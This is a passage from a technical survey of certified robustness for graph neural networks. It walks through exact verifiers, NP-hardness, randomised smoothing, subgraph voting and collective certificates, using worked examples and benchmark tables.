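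The solver finishes sooner if the bounds L and U are close together, and accounting for the attacker's budget helps to narrow the gap. Suppose a node has five incoming neighbours with values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker may delete up to two of the links from them. A bound that ignores the budget allows all five links to be deleted, so the sum could be 0. Under the budget, at least three links must remain, so the sum is at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Hojny and colleagues compute such bounds once before the search, and can also update them during the search as the solver fixes some edges and uses up part of the budget.

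For node classification, they allow only deletion because the set of graphs with added edges would be too large to search. They tested two-layer networks on Cora and CiteSeer, allowing up to ten deletions in total and up to five at any node. The solver settled all 2,708 nodes of Cora in an average of 0.10 seconds each, and all 3,312 nodes of CiteSeer in 0.07 seconds each. It found 82% of predictions stable on Cora and 88% on CiteSeer. These percentages are too high because the test compared the predicted class with only one other class, the next in the numbering. They also include stable predictions that are wrong, so they do not show whether the network beats a baseline that ignores the graph structure.

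The tighter bounds made no difference to the solver's speed on CiteSeer and slowed it down on Cora. These problems were too easy for the bounds to help. In this directed version of Cora, a paper has two incoming links on average. A typical two-hop neighbourhood would contain about 2 + 4 = 6 edges, which gives only 2^6 = 64 possible sets of deletions, although hubs have many more.

Robustness is far harder to verify when edges can be added, as the tests on ENZYMES suggest. This dataset contains 600 proteins, each a separate graph with about 33 nodes, and the network predicts one class for each graph. The attacker could add and delete edges. In the table, the local limit is the number of changes allowed at a graph's best-connected nodes, with fewer allowed at other nodes. The solver had two hours for each problem.

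| Local limit | Problems | Solved, basic bounds | Solved, tighter bounds | Average time, basic | Average time, tighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,915 | 5,579 | 5,831 | 606 s | 231 s |
| 3 | 5,855 | 4,149 | 4,977 | 2,629 s | 1,533 s |
| 4 | 5,901 | 3,003 | 4,012 | 4,164 s | 2,802 s |

A graph of 33 nodes took minutes to verify, while a node of Cora took a tenth of a second. Insertion is part of the reason, but these networks also had one more layer, and the prediction depended on every node of the graph. The tighter bounds were clearly worthwhile here. On another dataset, however, Hojny and colleagues spent an average of 6,045 seconds per problem computing even tighter bounds, which reduced the solving time by only 5 seconds.

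### Fast partial checks instead of a heavy solver

A general-purpose solver receives a long list of inequalities and doesn't know that they describe a graph. Lu and colleagues built a verifier called RobLight that works on the graph directly. It marks each edge as present, absent or unknown. At the start, every edge that the attacker may change is unknown. RobLight then repeats three steps:

1. Give every unknown edge its original status and run the network. If the prediction has changed, this graph is a successful attack.
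2. Compute intervals for all hidden values that hold whatever the unknown edges turn out to be. If the current class beats every rival even in the worst case, no attack exists in this branch.
3. If neither check gives an answer, pick an unknown edge and split the problem in two. One branch changes the edge and uses up one unit of the budget, and the other keeps it as it was.

Both checks are quick, but either may be inconclusive. The search is still exact because it can keep splitting until no unknown edges remain. In the worst case, it has to examine every combination of edges.

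The order of the splits greatly affects the running time. In an L-layer network, an edge r links away from t can influence t only if its effect starts by layer L − r, so RobLight splits on the closest edges first. After each split, it recomputes only the values that the changed edge can affect. Lu and colleagues timed the verifier with and without these shortcuts on Cora, with a budget of ten deletions. On the problems that every version could solve, the average time was 0.002 seconds with all the shortcuts, 0.048 seconds without the edge ordering and 5.1 seconds with no shortcuts.

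They compared RobLight with the tool of Hojny and colleagues and with GNNev, the exact verifier from the previous section, which also handles edge changes. All networks had four layers and summed the neighbours' values. The attacker could delete up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges, so each node gave four problems, and each tool had 300 seconds per problem. The table shows how many problems each tool solved when there was only one rival class, and its average time on those. Wisconsin is a network of 251 web pages.

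| Graph | Problems | RobLight | Hojny and colleagues | GNNev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 10,812 (0.4 s) | 8,912 (54 s) | 7,509 (27 s) |
| CiteSeer | 13,248 | 13,222 (0.1 s) | 12,935 (13 s) | 12,193 (15 s) |
| Wisconsin | 1,004 | 992 (1.2 s) | 844 (39 s) | 768 (18 s) |

The older tools worked less well on deeper networks because the number of possible edge deletions grows rapidly with depth. If each node has two incoming links, two layers cover about 2 + 4 = 6 edges, which gives 64 combinations of kept and deleted edges. Four layers cover about 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 edges, which gives about a billion combinations.

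On Cora, RobLight proved stability in 84% of the problems when it checked one rival class, but in 63% when it checked all of them.

RobLight can also find the exact number of deletions needed to change a prediction. For the four-layer network on Cora, no set of deletions could change 1,447 of the 2,708 predictions, while a single deletion could change 580. The search ran out of time for only 17 nodes. The links in this version of Cora have a direction, so no deletion can change the prediction for a paper without incoming links, which may account for part of the 1,447.

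Lu and colleagues again used small graphs to test insertion. On ENZYMES, with up to five edges added or deleted, RobLight solved 3,385 of 3,600 problems within ten minutes each, while the older tool solved 672. They knew of no exact results for networks with more than four layers or more than 32 hidden values per node. RobLight leaves attributes fixed. The encoding of Hojny and colleagues can combine attribute and edge changes, but they tested only edge changes.

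### What the complexity results rule out

Lu and colleagues use a very small graph to prove that exact verification under edge changes is NP-complete. Their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of positive whole numbers add up to a target.

A verifier that was always exact and fast could solve every subset-sum problem quickly, because any such problem can be turned into a question about deleting edges. For example, to find out whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 6 add up to 8, we can link four nodes with the values 3, 5, 6 and −8 to one node v. A fixed two-layer network adds up the values that reach v and takes the absolute value, which two ReLUs can compute as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). It predicts one class if the result is below 1/2 and another if it is above. The sum is 6 at first, and an attacker who may delete up to three of the four links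 can change the prediction only by making the remaining values add up to exactly 0. Deleting the link from the node with value 6 does this, since 3 + 5 − 8 = 0. If the target were 10, the attack would fail because no selection of 3, 5 and 6 adds up to 10.

Every link in this graph leads directly to v, and the attacker only deletes links. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs that follow the sum, not from distant nodes or insertion. The PageRank models have no ReLU after the averaging, which is why an exact and fast method can exist for them under local budgets.

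Hardness alone does not separate graphs from images, since the proof closely follows earlier ones for ordinary neural networks. However, a given image classifier accepts inputs of only one size, so the problem can become harder in this sense only if the network grows. With graph neural networks that use sums or means, the problem can become harder as the graph grows, even for one fixed network.

The hardness result concerns the worst case, so verification may still be feasible in many practical cases. If the budget is a small fixed number B, a verifier can check every allowed graph, but the number of these grows as the number of changeable edges to the power B. This soon becomes impractical on a large graph when edges can be inserted. The proof also relies on the subset-sum problem, which is hard only when the numbers are very large, so it does not show whether verification is hard for a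 fixed network on a graph like Cora, where every attribute is 0 or 1.

For a given graph and a finite list of possible edits, a computer can in principle determine exactly whether a prediction is robust by trying every combination of edits. Lu and colleagues contrast this with work on whether a network behaves correctly on all possible inputs. Trying every graph is impossible in that case, so limits on what can be proved about all graphs do not carry over to the robustness of one prediction on one graph.

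## Can random deletion or voting give guarantees for any message-passing network?

The certificates in the last two sections analyse a network layer by layer. Each covers only certain architectures, and most become slower or looser as the network grows. In randomised smoothing, the defender runs any network on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The proof uses only each class's share of the votes, so it doesn't require analysing the layers. The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not to the original network.

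### Voting on noisy images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form for images. Take any image classifier f and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f picks most often over many noisy copies. Suppose f picks the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then the smoothed prediction stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

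R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function; for example, Φ⁻¹(0.85) is about 1.04.

The proof is simplest with two classes. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows the top class's share of the original cloud, p_A, but not where in the cloud those votes lie, so must assume the worst arrangement. Cohen and colleagues show that in this arrangement a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the classes. After the shift, the top class has a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half if ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 0.85 to 0.15, the prediction is safe up to a radius of about 0.52.

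Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network, so the defender estimates them from random samples and uses a cautious lower limit for p_A. The certificate therefore has a small probability α of being wrong, which the defender chooses in advance.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct and stable at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, these figures fell to 12% and 44%, because a larger radius needs more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

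### Noise for a sparse graph

A graph like Cora-ML consists of zeros and ones, so the natural way to add noise is to flip each entry with some probability. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) shows why using the same probability for zeros and ones fails. At 1%, each of Cora-ML's 2,810 nodes would gain about 28 random edges, compared with an average of about six real ones. That much noise would obscure the graph's structure, but a much lower rate would give almost no guarantee.

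They therefore use two rates. Each 1 turns into a 0 with probability p₋, and each 0 turns into a 1 with probability p₊. Because a sparse graph has few 1s, p₋ can be high without changing many entries, while p₊ has to stay low.

We can work out the certificate for one change by hand. Let p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, and suppose that the attacker deletes one word from one paper. That word appears in 40% of the noisy copies of the original graph, but in only 1% of the noisy copies of the attacked graph. All other entries behave the same way in both. Let the top class have 85% of the original votes. In the worst case, it wins every copy that contains the word, because those copies nearly vanish after the attack. They account for 40 of the 85 percentage points. The other 45 come from the copies without the word, which make up 60% of the total, so the top class wins three quarters of these. After the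 attack it still has at least

1% + ¾ · 99% ≈ 75%

of the votes, and the prediction is safe.

If the attacker adds a word instead, the same reasoning leaves the top class with just under 52% of the votes. So a vote share of 85% is enough to certify two deletions but only one addition. For larger attacks, the copies are grouped by how many of the attacked entries the noise has flipped. With r_a additions and r_d deletions, there are r_a + r_d + 1 groups. The worst case assigns the top class's votes to these groups in order, starting with the groups whose share of the copies shrinks by the largest factor under the attack.

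The table gives the average number of attribute changes that a smoothed GCN provably withstood. The first row uses the same rate for both kinds of flip.

| Noise | Deletions withstood | Additions withstood |
|---|---|---|
| p₋ = p₊ = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |

Edges were harder to certify than attributes, and added edges were the hardest. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that most nodes have few links, so a few new ones can easily change a prediction. The noise rates are another reason. When they certified edges and attributes together, they deleted each existing edge with probability p₋ = 0.4 and added each missing edge with probability p₊ = 0.00002. An edge that the attacker adds therefore appears in 60% of the noisy copies of the attacked graph but in almost none of the copies of the original, so the original votes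 give almost no information about graphs with that edge. To certify even one added edge, the top class needs about 99.998% of the votes, compared with 80% for one deleted edge.

Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the networks they tested was really robust, especially to changes in graph structure. Their method has the great advantage of working for any graph neural network. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, also from 2020, proves a smoothing guarantee for any such network when edges change.

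Because the certificate treats the network as a black box, it depends on how many entries the attacker changes but not on where they are. A changed word in the target paper counts the same as one ten links away, although the second cannot affect a two-layer network's prediction for that paper. Image classifiers usually have no pixels that are harmless in this way, so treating them as black boxes weakens the certificate less.

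For images, training the smoothed classifier directly, instead of training the base classifier on noisy data, had improved results, but Bojchevski and colleagues saw no improvement for node classification. They suggest this may be because one change to a graph can affect the predictions for many nodes, while one change to an image affects only that image.

### Intercepting messages

Scholten and colleagues use the one fact that holds for every message-passing network: an attacker's node can affect the target only if a message from it arrives. Their attacker controls up to ρ nodes and can rewrite all of their attributes at test time, but cannot change edges. The defender alters each copy of the graph in two ways:

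- Each edge disappears with probability p_d.
- Each node is masked with probability p_a, which means that a fixed list of numbers, learned in training, replaces all its attributes.

A masked node still passes on messages from other nodes. Only its own attributes are hidden.

Let Δ be the probability that at least one message from the attacker's nodes reaches the target t. To compare the original graph with the attacked one, apply the same random deletions and masks to both. Whenever no message from the attacker gets through, the network reads exactly the same numbers for t in both graphs and casts the same vote. At most a share Δ of the votes can therefore change. In the worst case the top class loses all of that share and the runner-up gains it, so the prediction is safe if

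p_A − Δ > p_B + Δ

or, put differently, if the gap between the two classes exceeds 2Δ.

It remains to compute Δ. Take one attacker's node w, different from t, and a path q from w to t with |q| edges. All of its edges survive with probability (1 − p_d)^|q|, so the deletions cut it with probability 1 − (1 − p_d)^|q|. If the paths share no edges, the probability that the deletions cut all of them is the product of these numbers. A message gets through if at least one path survives and w is not masked:

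Δ_w = (1 − p_a) · [1 − product of (1 − (1 − p_d)^|q|) over all paths q from w to t]

The product covers every path of at most k edges that visits no node twice, where k is the number of layers. If w is t itself, edges don't matter and Δ_t = 1 − p_a. With one or two layers the formula is exact, because two such paths from the same node never share an edge. In deeper networks they can share edges, and the formula then overestimates the attacker's chances, so the certificate remains valid but is more conservative.

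Suppose a two-layer network runs on the six-node path c – a – t – b – d – e, with p_d = 0.4 and p_a = 0.6, and the vote on t's class is 0.85 to 0.15, a gap of 0.70.

| Attacker at | Δ | Gap needed | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.40 | 0.80 | no |
| a or b | 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.48 | yes |
| c or d | 0.6² · 0.4 = 0.144 | 0.288 | yes |
| e | 0 | 0 | yes |

No value at a, however extreme, can change the vote for t. In the plain averaging network, setting c to −9 was enough to change the prediction for t. But the defender usually does not know which node the attacker controls. If it may be t itself, the smoothed prediction for t cannot be certified against an attacker who controls even one node. If the defender can be sure that the data at t is unaltered, the prediction is certified against an attacker who controls any one other node.

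For several attackers, Scholten and colleagues take the ρ largest values of Δ_w and combine them as if they were independent:

Δ ≤ 1 − (1 − Δ_1)(1 − Δ_2) … (1 − Δ_ρ)

With attackers at both a and b, Δ = 1 − 0.76² ≈ 0.42, which requires a gap of 0.84, more than this vote has. With attackers at both c and d, Δ ≈ 0.27, and the vote's gap is large enough. Attackers at a and c share the edge from a to t, so they often fail together, and their exact Δ is about 0.33 rather than the 0.35 given by the formula. Assuming independence tends to lose little, because an attacker would prefer to spread out over separate branches, where the formula is exact.

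Distance helps the defender here because a longer path has more edges that can be deleted, but having more paths makes a message more likely to get through. With the same rates, a message from a node two links from the target gets through with probability 0.30 if the two nodes share three neighbours, which is higher than the probability for a direct neighbour with a single path. Takahashi's attacks depended on shared neighbours in the same way.

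### What interception achieves

The certificate can cover only a limited number of attackers, whichever network is used. Even a unanimous vote has a gap of 1, so Δ must stay below 0.5. When the defender only masks nodes, Δ is 1 − p_a^ρ, where ρ is the number of attackers. With p_a = 0.85, Δ is 0.48 for four attackers and 0.56 for five, so the method can certify robustness against at most four. Gaussian smoothing has no such limit, because its certified radius grows without bound as the vote approaches unanimity.

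Scholten and colleagues tested two-layer networks on citation graphs, including a smoothed graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. With p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794, it reached 79% accuracy on Cora-ML. At these rates, Δ ≈ 0.14 for a single neighbour and Δ ≈ 0.10 for a single node two links away, connected by one path. By the formula above, a unanimous vote withstands at most four attackers among the neighbours or six attackers two links away. These numbers are small, but each attacker may rewrite all of its attributes.

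The older smoothing certificate is far weaker than message interception against such an attacker. Scholten and colleagues convert it by dividing the number of changes it allows by the number of attributes per node. A Cora-ML paper has 2,879 attributes, so a certificate for ten changed words covers less than one hundredth of a paper. The two methods suit different attackers. An attacker who changes a few words in each of twenty papers would count as twenty attackers under message interception, far more than that method can certify against.

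On Cora-ML, the certificates stopped improving after about 2,000 random copies, which took 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds to list the paths. The method of Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and took up to 25 minutes. Scholten and colleagues suspect that the ceiling on the radius explains the difference. More samples bring the estimated vote closer to its true value, but the ceiling means that the extra precision soon stops increasing the radius.

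Removing edges before certification also helps, because it leaves fewer paths for messages and fewer nodes within reach. When Scholten and colleagues reduced Cora-ML from 15,962 directed edges to 14,606 at test time, accuracy stayed at 80% and the share of nodes certified against attackers two links away rose significantly. In another test, they deleted edges until every test node's receptive field was a tree, for which they can compute Δ exactly, and accuracy fell only from 79% to 77%. Both results assume that the attacker acts after the edges are removed and cannot influence which ones are removed.

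Masking also hides the target's own attributes in most copies. To compensate, Scholten and colleagues have the network classify the target a second time, unmasked and without edges, and add the two sets of scores. This improved the balance between accuracy and robustness to distant attackers, but it removes any guarantee against an attacker who controls the target itself.

They also compared message interception with randomised ablation, an image method that hides all but k randomly chosen pixels. Ablation could hide nodes instead of pixels, but its certificate would not depend on the graph's edges. In a graph without edges, no node can affect any other, so message interception certifies each prediction against any number of attackers at other nodes. The ablation certificate would still count all those attackers as if they could affect the prediction.

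The main restriction is that the defender has to know the edges. The bound still holds if the attacker deletes edges, but a new edge can add any number of paths. On the six-node graph, adding an edge between t and e raises Δ for e from 0 to 0.24. The certificate covers such an attack only if the defender knows which edges are new, and then the defender could remove them.

### Voting over subgraphs

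Random noise is not the only way to limit how many votes an attacker can reach. The defender can also divide the graph into T fixed parts, classify the target once in each and count the votes. Let c_A be the number of votes for the winner and c_B the number for the runner-up. One altered vote narrows the gap by at most 2, so the prediction is safe as long as the attacker can alter no more than

M = (c_A − c_B)/2, rounded down

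votes. If the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up, one first subtracts 1 from the gap. With 30 parts and a vote of 24 to 6, M is 9. M can never exceed T/2. Nothing here is random, so the guarantee holds with certainty and not just with high probability.

The difficulty is ensuring that one change affects few votes. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) describes how an earlier method, GNNCert, does this for networks that classify whole graphs. GNNCert applies a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any text into a seemingly random number, to the names of an edge's two ends, and uses the result to assign the edge to one of the parts. Adding or deleting an edge then changes only one part and at most one vote.

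Li and Wang extend the idea to node classification and to attackers who can also add nodes, delete nodes and rewrite attributes. In their edge-centric division, every part contains all the nodes with all their attributes, but only about 1/T of the edges. If the attacker rewrites the attributes of a node u, the altered attributes appear in every part. However, in a part where u has no edges, it sends no messages and so cannot affect the vote for any other node. The number of altered votes for any other node is therefore at most the number of edges at u.

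That is still a weak guarantee against a well-connected node, or against a new account that links to thousands of others. The node-centric division strengthens it by splitting each edge between u and v into two arrows, u → v and v → u, and assigning each arrow to a part by the name of the node it starts from. The split is needed because edges carry messages both ways, so putting all of u's unsplit edges in one part would also bring the edges of u's neighbours into several parts at once. With arrows, all the messages that u sends are in one part, and in the other parts u can only receive. Rewriting u, deleting it or adding it as a new node therefore changes at most one vote for any other node, however many links u has.

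A new edge between u and v alters at most one vote for any target, even though it adds an arrow to two parts. In the part that holds u's arrows, v sends nothing (unless both nodes share that part), so the new arrow changes only the value at v. In the part that holds v's arrows, the new arrow there changes only the value at u.

These proofs concern a changed node's effect on other nodes. If the attacker rewrites the target's own attributes, the new attributes appear in all T parts and every vote may change. The claim to cover arbitrary perturbations must therefore exclude these changes.

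Li and Wang report certified accuracy of about 70% against 200 changes on node-classification graphs. They compare their voting method with Bi-RS, which randomly deletes edges and whole nodes to protect against injected nodes. When each injected node had up to five links, the edge-centric division did about as well as Bi-RS and the node-centric division did much better. The voting method was also far faster. The table gives ordinary accuracy for a GCN and the time needed to certify the test nodes.

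| Graph | Plain GCN | Edge-centric | Node-centric | Time, Bi-RS | Time, edge-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73% | 70% | 68% | 1,658 s | 7 s |
| Citeseer | 66% | 65% | 67% | 1,943 s | 8 s |
| PubMed | 86% | 81% | 82% | 60,589 s | 45 s |

A simple count explains most of how predictions can survive 200 changes when each paper has only about six links. On the six-node graph, t has two links, so if we divide the graph into five parts, at most two of them contain a link of t. In the other three, t is isolated and the network classifies it by its own attributes alone. Those three votes are identical and form a majority, so the neighbours' messages cannot affect the result.

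The same holds for any node with d links when T is greater than 2d, because at least T − d of the votes are based on the node in isolation, and these decide the outcome. Under the node-centric division, a node with d links also receives messages in at most d parts. Since M cannot exceed T/2, a certificate against 200 changes needs at least 400 parts. With 400 parts, a node with six links is isolated in at least 394, and M is at least 193 whatever the network has learned. For nearly all papers in a citation network, the voting classifier is then equivalent to a baseline that ignores links, but takes T times as long to run. Li and Wang compare their method only with other certified defences, not with such a baseline.

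Voting can make good use of neighbours when nodes have more than T/2 links. Amazon2M, a graph of 2.4 million products linked when customers often buy them together, has about 50 links per node. With 80 parts, accuracy on this graph was 68%, compared with 72% for the undefended network, and the running time rose from 1.1 to 107 seconds. The method tolerated up to 50 changed edges and nodes on this graph, but tolerating that many requires at least 100 parts.

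The same kind of voting also defends against poisoning if the defender divides the training data too, as *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does.

### Repairing the noisy graphs

Both approaches damage the graph before the network processes it. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to repair that damage in *AuditVotes*. They note that smoothing with p₊ = 0.1, which allows certificates against more added edges, pushes accuracy below 50%. This drop is unsurprising, because on Cora-ML that setting gives every node about 281 random neighbours.

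Their main remedy is to clean each noisy copy before the network classifies it. A separate model, trained to predict edges, scores every pair of nodes by how similar their attributes are. The cleaning step removes edges between dissimilar nodes and adds edges between very similar ones. The noise rates determine how many edges it removes and adds, so a copy with many random edges loses more of them. The scores depend only on attributes, so they can be calculated once and reused for thousands of copies.

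The cleaning step needs no new proof, because a smoothing certificate holds for any base classifier, including one that cleans its input first. On Citeseer, with noise strong enough to certify up to 20 added edges, cleaning raised ordinary accuracy from 14.7% to 70.9%. The starting accuracy was below the roughly 17% expected from guessing uniformly among Citeseer's six classes. Certified accuracy without cleaning was also 14.7%, so every correct prediction was stable. Most likely, the smoothed network had given nearly all nodes the same class.

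The improvement has a drawback that does not appear in the accuracy figures. At p₊ = 0.1, each Citeseer node has about 211 random edges and fewer than four real ones, so a cleaned copy consists largely of edges selected using node attributes. The network still averages over other nodes, which may be useful, but the attacker's edges do little harm partly because real edges contribute little to the predictions.

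AuditVotes also filters the votes. The network assigns a confidence to the class it picks for each copy, and the filter drops votes with low confidence. The remaining votes agree more often, which widens the gap. With both steps, certified accuracy on Citeseer against 20 added edges rose to 72.6%, and running time increased by less than 1%.

The filter needs a new proof because an attack can change which votes it drops. Lai and colleagues state a theorem that the usual certificate remains valid for any filter that depends only on the noisy copy, if each class's share is computed from the remaining votes. The theorem is too strong as stated, and the example with p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01 is a counterexample.

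An edge of the original graph survives in 40% of the copies. Suppose that all copies with one particular edge vote for A with high confidence. Of the copies without it, one in twelve votes for B with high confidence, and the filter drops the rest. The remaining votes are 40% of all copies for A and 5% for B, so A has 89% of them. The earlier calculation certified one deletion at 85%, so the theorem also certifies A against one deletion here. But if the attacker deletes this edge, it appears in only 1% of the copies. A twelfth of the other 99% vote for B, which is about 8% of all copies, so B wins by about 8 to 1.

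A certificate has to cover cases like this one, even though it is artificial and a trained network may never behave this way. A safe version would treat each dropped vote as a vote for no class and calculate with shares of all copies, here 40% and 5%. It would give no certificate in this example. It would also lower some of the certified accuracies reported with the filter, depending on how many votes the filter drops.

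Cleaning also helps when the defender divides the graph into parts, where the problem is missing edges rather than random ones. It raised GNNCert's ordinary accuracy on Cora-ML by 12.7% and its certified accuracy by 13.9%. These results do not depend on the filter, so the flaw in the filter's theorem does not affect them. The added edges also come from the attributes here, so an attacker who can only change edges cannot influence which ones are added. An attacker who can change attributes could alter the similarity scores and therefore the edges in every part, in which case a changed node would no longer be limited to altering one vote.

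## How many predictions can one attack change at once?

On the six-node path, an attacker with two flips can change the prediction for t by flipping t and a. If there are two separate copies of this path, changing the prediction for t in both takes four flips, because a flip in one path has no effect on the other. An attacker with three flips can therefore change either prediction but not both.

A graph neural network classifies all nodes from the same graph, so an attacker has to choose one altered graph for all of them. Certificates computed separately for each node ignore this constraint. If three flips are enough to change either of two predictions on its own, neither node gets a certificate, and the defender counts zero robust predictions. That count assumes the attacker can use a different altered graph against each node.

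A collective certificate takes this into account. The two counts are

separate: the number of nodes v with f_v(G′) = f_v(G) for every G′ in B(G)

collective: the minimum, over all G′ in B(G), of the number of nodes v with f_v(G′) = f_v(G)

The collective count is always at least as large as the node-by-node count, because a node that keeps its class on every allowed graph also keeps it on the graph that changes the most predictions.

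### Overlapping neighbourhoods

In a connected graph, receptive fields overlap, so one flip can harm several nodes. The original six-node path shows how much of the advantage remains. All six nodes start in the positive class, and the table gives their scores under two attacks.

| | c | a | t | b | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7/9 | 4/9 | 1/6 |
| Fewest flips that change the class | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
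| Score after flipping t and b | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/9 | −1/3 | −2/9 | −1/6 |
| Score after flipping t and a | −1/6 | −2/9 | −1/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1/6 |

With a budget of two flips, no node has its own certificate. Checking every pair of flips shows that none changes more than four of the six predictions, so at least two always stay the same. Flipping t and b leaves the predictions for a and c unchanged, while flipping t and a leaves those for b, d and e unchanged. No node is in both groups, so the guarantee covers how many predictions stay the same but not which ones.

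### Dividing a budget between receptive fields

A real graph has too many possible attacks to check one by one. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt et al., 2021) instead combines existing certificates that each cover one node's prediction, called base certificates. Suppose first that the attacker can only add attributes. The base certificate for node n then gives a number p_n, the smallest number of additions for which it no longer guarantees the prediction. The method also uses an indicator ψ_nm, which is 1 if node m lies in the receptive field of n and 0 otherwise.

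Changes outside the receptive field of n cannot affect n, so undoing them all leaves its prediction as it was. The base certificate therefore only has to cover the changes inside the field. Let b_m be the number of additions at node m, R the global budget, and t_n a variable that is 1 if node n loses its guarantee. The attacker's best plan solves

maximise the sum of t_n over all target nodes n

subject to: sum of ψ_nm · b_m over all m ≥ p_n · t_n, for every n

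sum of b_m over all m ≤ R

Each b_m is a whole number, and each t_n is 0 or 1. The first constraint lets the attacker count node n only after making at least p_n changes in its receptive field. The collective certificate is the number of target nodes minus the maximum.

On the six-node path with two flips, this program certifies one node, although two survive. The program counts the flips in a receptive field but ignores which ones they are. Flipping t and a puts both flips in b's receptive field, so the program counts b as lost, even though b's score falls only to 1/9.

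When the attacker can make several kinds of changes, a single threshold is not enough. A node might lose its guarantee after four attribute deletions, two edge deletions, or one edge deletion plus two attribute deletions. Schuchardt and colleagues store all such minimal combinations for each node, and the attacker has to reach at least one of them to remove that node's guarantee. Further constraints can limit the changes at each node and the number of nodes the attacker controls, even if the base certificate has no such limits.

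They prove that the program is tight when the base certificates come from the randomised smoothing of Bojchevski and colleagues, so nobody can prove a better bound from the vote shares and receptive fields alone. Knowing more about the network can still improve the bound, as knowing the weights did on the path.

Solving the program exactly is slow. On Cora, the time for one certificate rose from less than a second to 64 hours for edge deletions and 94 hours for attribute deletions, so the tests had to stop at budgets of around ten. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program. The bound remains valid because this only gives the attacker more options. In their tests on small budgets, the change lowered the certified ratio by at most about 4%.

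Allowing fractions can weaken the certificate more in other cases. Suppose ten nodes share one receptive field, each prediction takes two changes to flip, and the attacker can make only one. All ten are safe, but the relaxed program counts each as half lost and certifies only five. A defender can avoid this by also counting the nodes certified individually and keeping the larger number.

### From 7 deletions to 351

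Schuchardt and colleagues tested mainly two-layer networks on citation graphs and on two graphs built from text collections, Reuters and WebKB, in which every node has three links. The table gives their "average certifiable radius", measured in changed attributes across the whole graph. The last column gives the time to compute one collective certificate once the base certificates are available.

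| Graph | Base certificate | Changes | Separate | Collective | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Smoothing | Deletions | 7.18 | 351.73 | 0.29 s |
| Reuters | Smoothing | Deletions | 6.54 | 265.62 | 0.11 s |
| WebKB | Smoothing | Deletions | 8.08 | 309.32 | 0.12 s |
| Citeseer | Dual method | Additions, at most 21 per node | 17.12 | 971.36 | 0.39 s |

The relaxed program took 2 seconds on Cora-ML and 336 seconds on PubMed, which has about seven times as many nodes.

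A rough count explains most of the increase. An average Citeseer paper has about 14 papers within two links, including itself, so the graph's 2,110 papers would fill about 150 separate neighbourhoods of that size. If seven deletions are enough to break the guarantees in one neighbourhood, breaking them in all 150 would take about 1,050 deletions. On Cora-ML, the method could certify some predictions against more than 1,000 deletions.

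All five graphs in these tests are sparse, and by the same count the gain would probably be small on a dense graph. In Polblogs, a two-hop neighbourhood contains an estimated 749 of the 1,222 nodes, so a change almost anywhere would count against most predictions at once.

The advantage also held when the attacker could delete both attributes and edges. On Cora-ML, the collective method certified half the nodes against up to 39 attribute deletions, compared with 6 for the separate count. Adding a limit of one edge deletion per node more than doubled the certified ratio at a global budget of 1,000 deletions. If the attacker can add edges, every receptive field has to include the whole graph, so the collective count is no better than the separate one.

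### What the average radius means

An average of 351.73 does not mean that a typical paper's class withstands 351 deletions. If ω(r) is the certified ratio at a global budget of r changes, the average is

(sum of r · ω(r)) / (sum of ω(r)), over all budgets r

The formula averages over budgets, weighting each by the share of nodes still certified at that budget. Suppose every node is separately certified for exactly 10 changes. The certified ratio is then 100% for budgets from 0 to 10 and zero for larger budgets, so the formula gives 5, half the number of changes each node is certified to withstand.

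A long tail can also push the average up. Suppose all nodes are certified at budgets up to 10, but only 10% are certified at budgets from 11 to 1,000. The average is then about 455, although 90% of nodes have no guarantee above a budget of 10. The certified ratio at a chosen budget is therefore easier to interpret.

Neither number guarantees that a particular node's prediction will hold. An attacker who targets one paper can spend all 351 deletions in its neighbourhood, and the collective certificate for a single target is the same as its separate certificate. The same holds for a group of targets that lie close together. Separate certificates are the right measure for a user who fears an attack on one account, while the collective number is more useful to a platform whose losses depend on how many accounts it misclassifies.

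### Injected nodes

An attacker who adds nodes also adds edges, and so can extend any receptive field. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai and colleagues restore a collective guarantee by limiting the number of edges instead. The attacker may add up to ρ nodes with any attributes at test time, each with at most τ edges. Under these limits, the attacker can reach any node in the graph, but not all of them at once.

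The defender uses randomised smoothing that deletes each edge with probability p_e and each node, along with its links, with probability p_n. A message along a direct link then gets through with probability s = (1 − p_e)(1 − p_n), and a message along a two-step path with probability s². If k₁ direct links and k₂ two-step paths lead from injected nodes to v, the probability that at least one message arrives is at most

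1 − (1 − s)^k₁ · (1 − s²)^k₂

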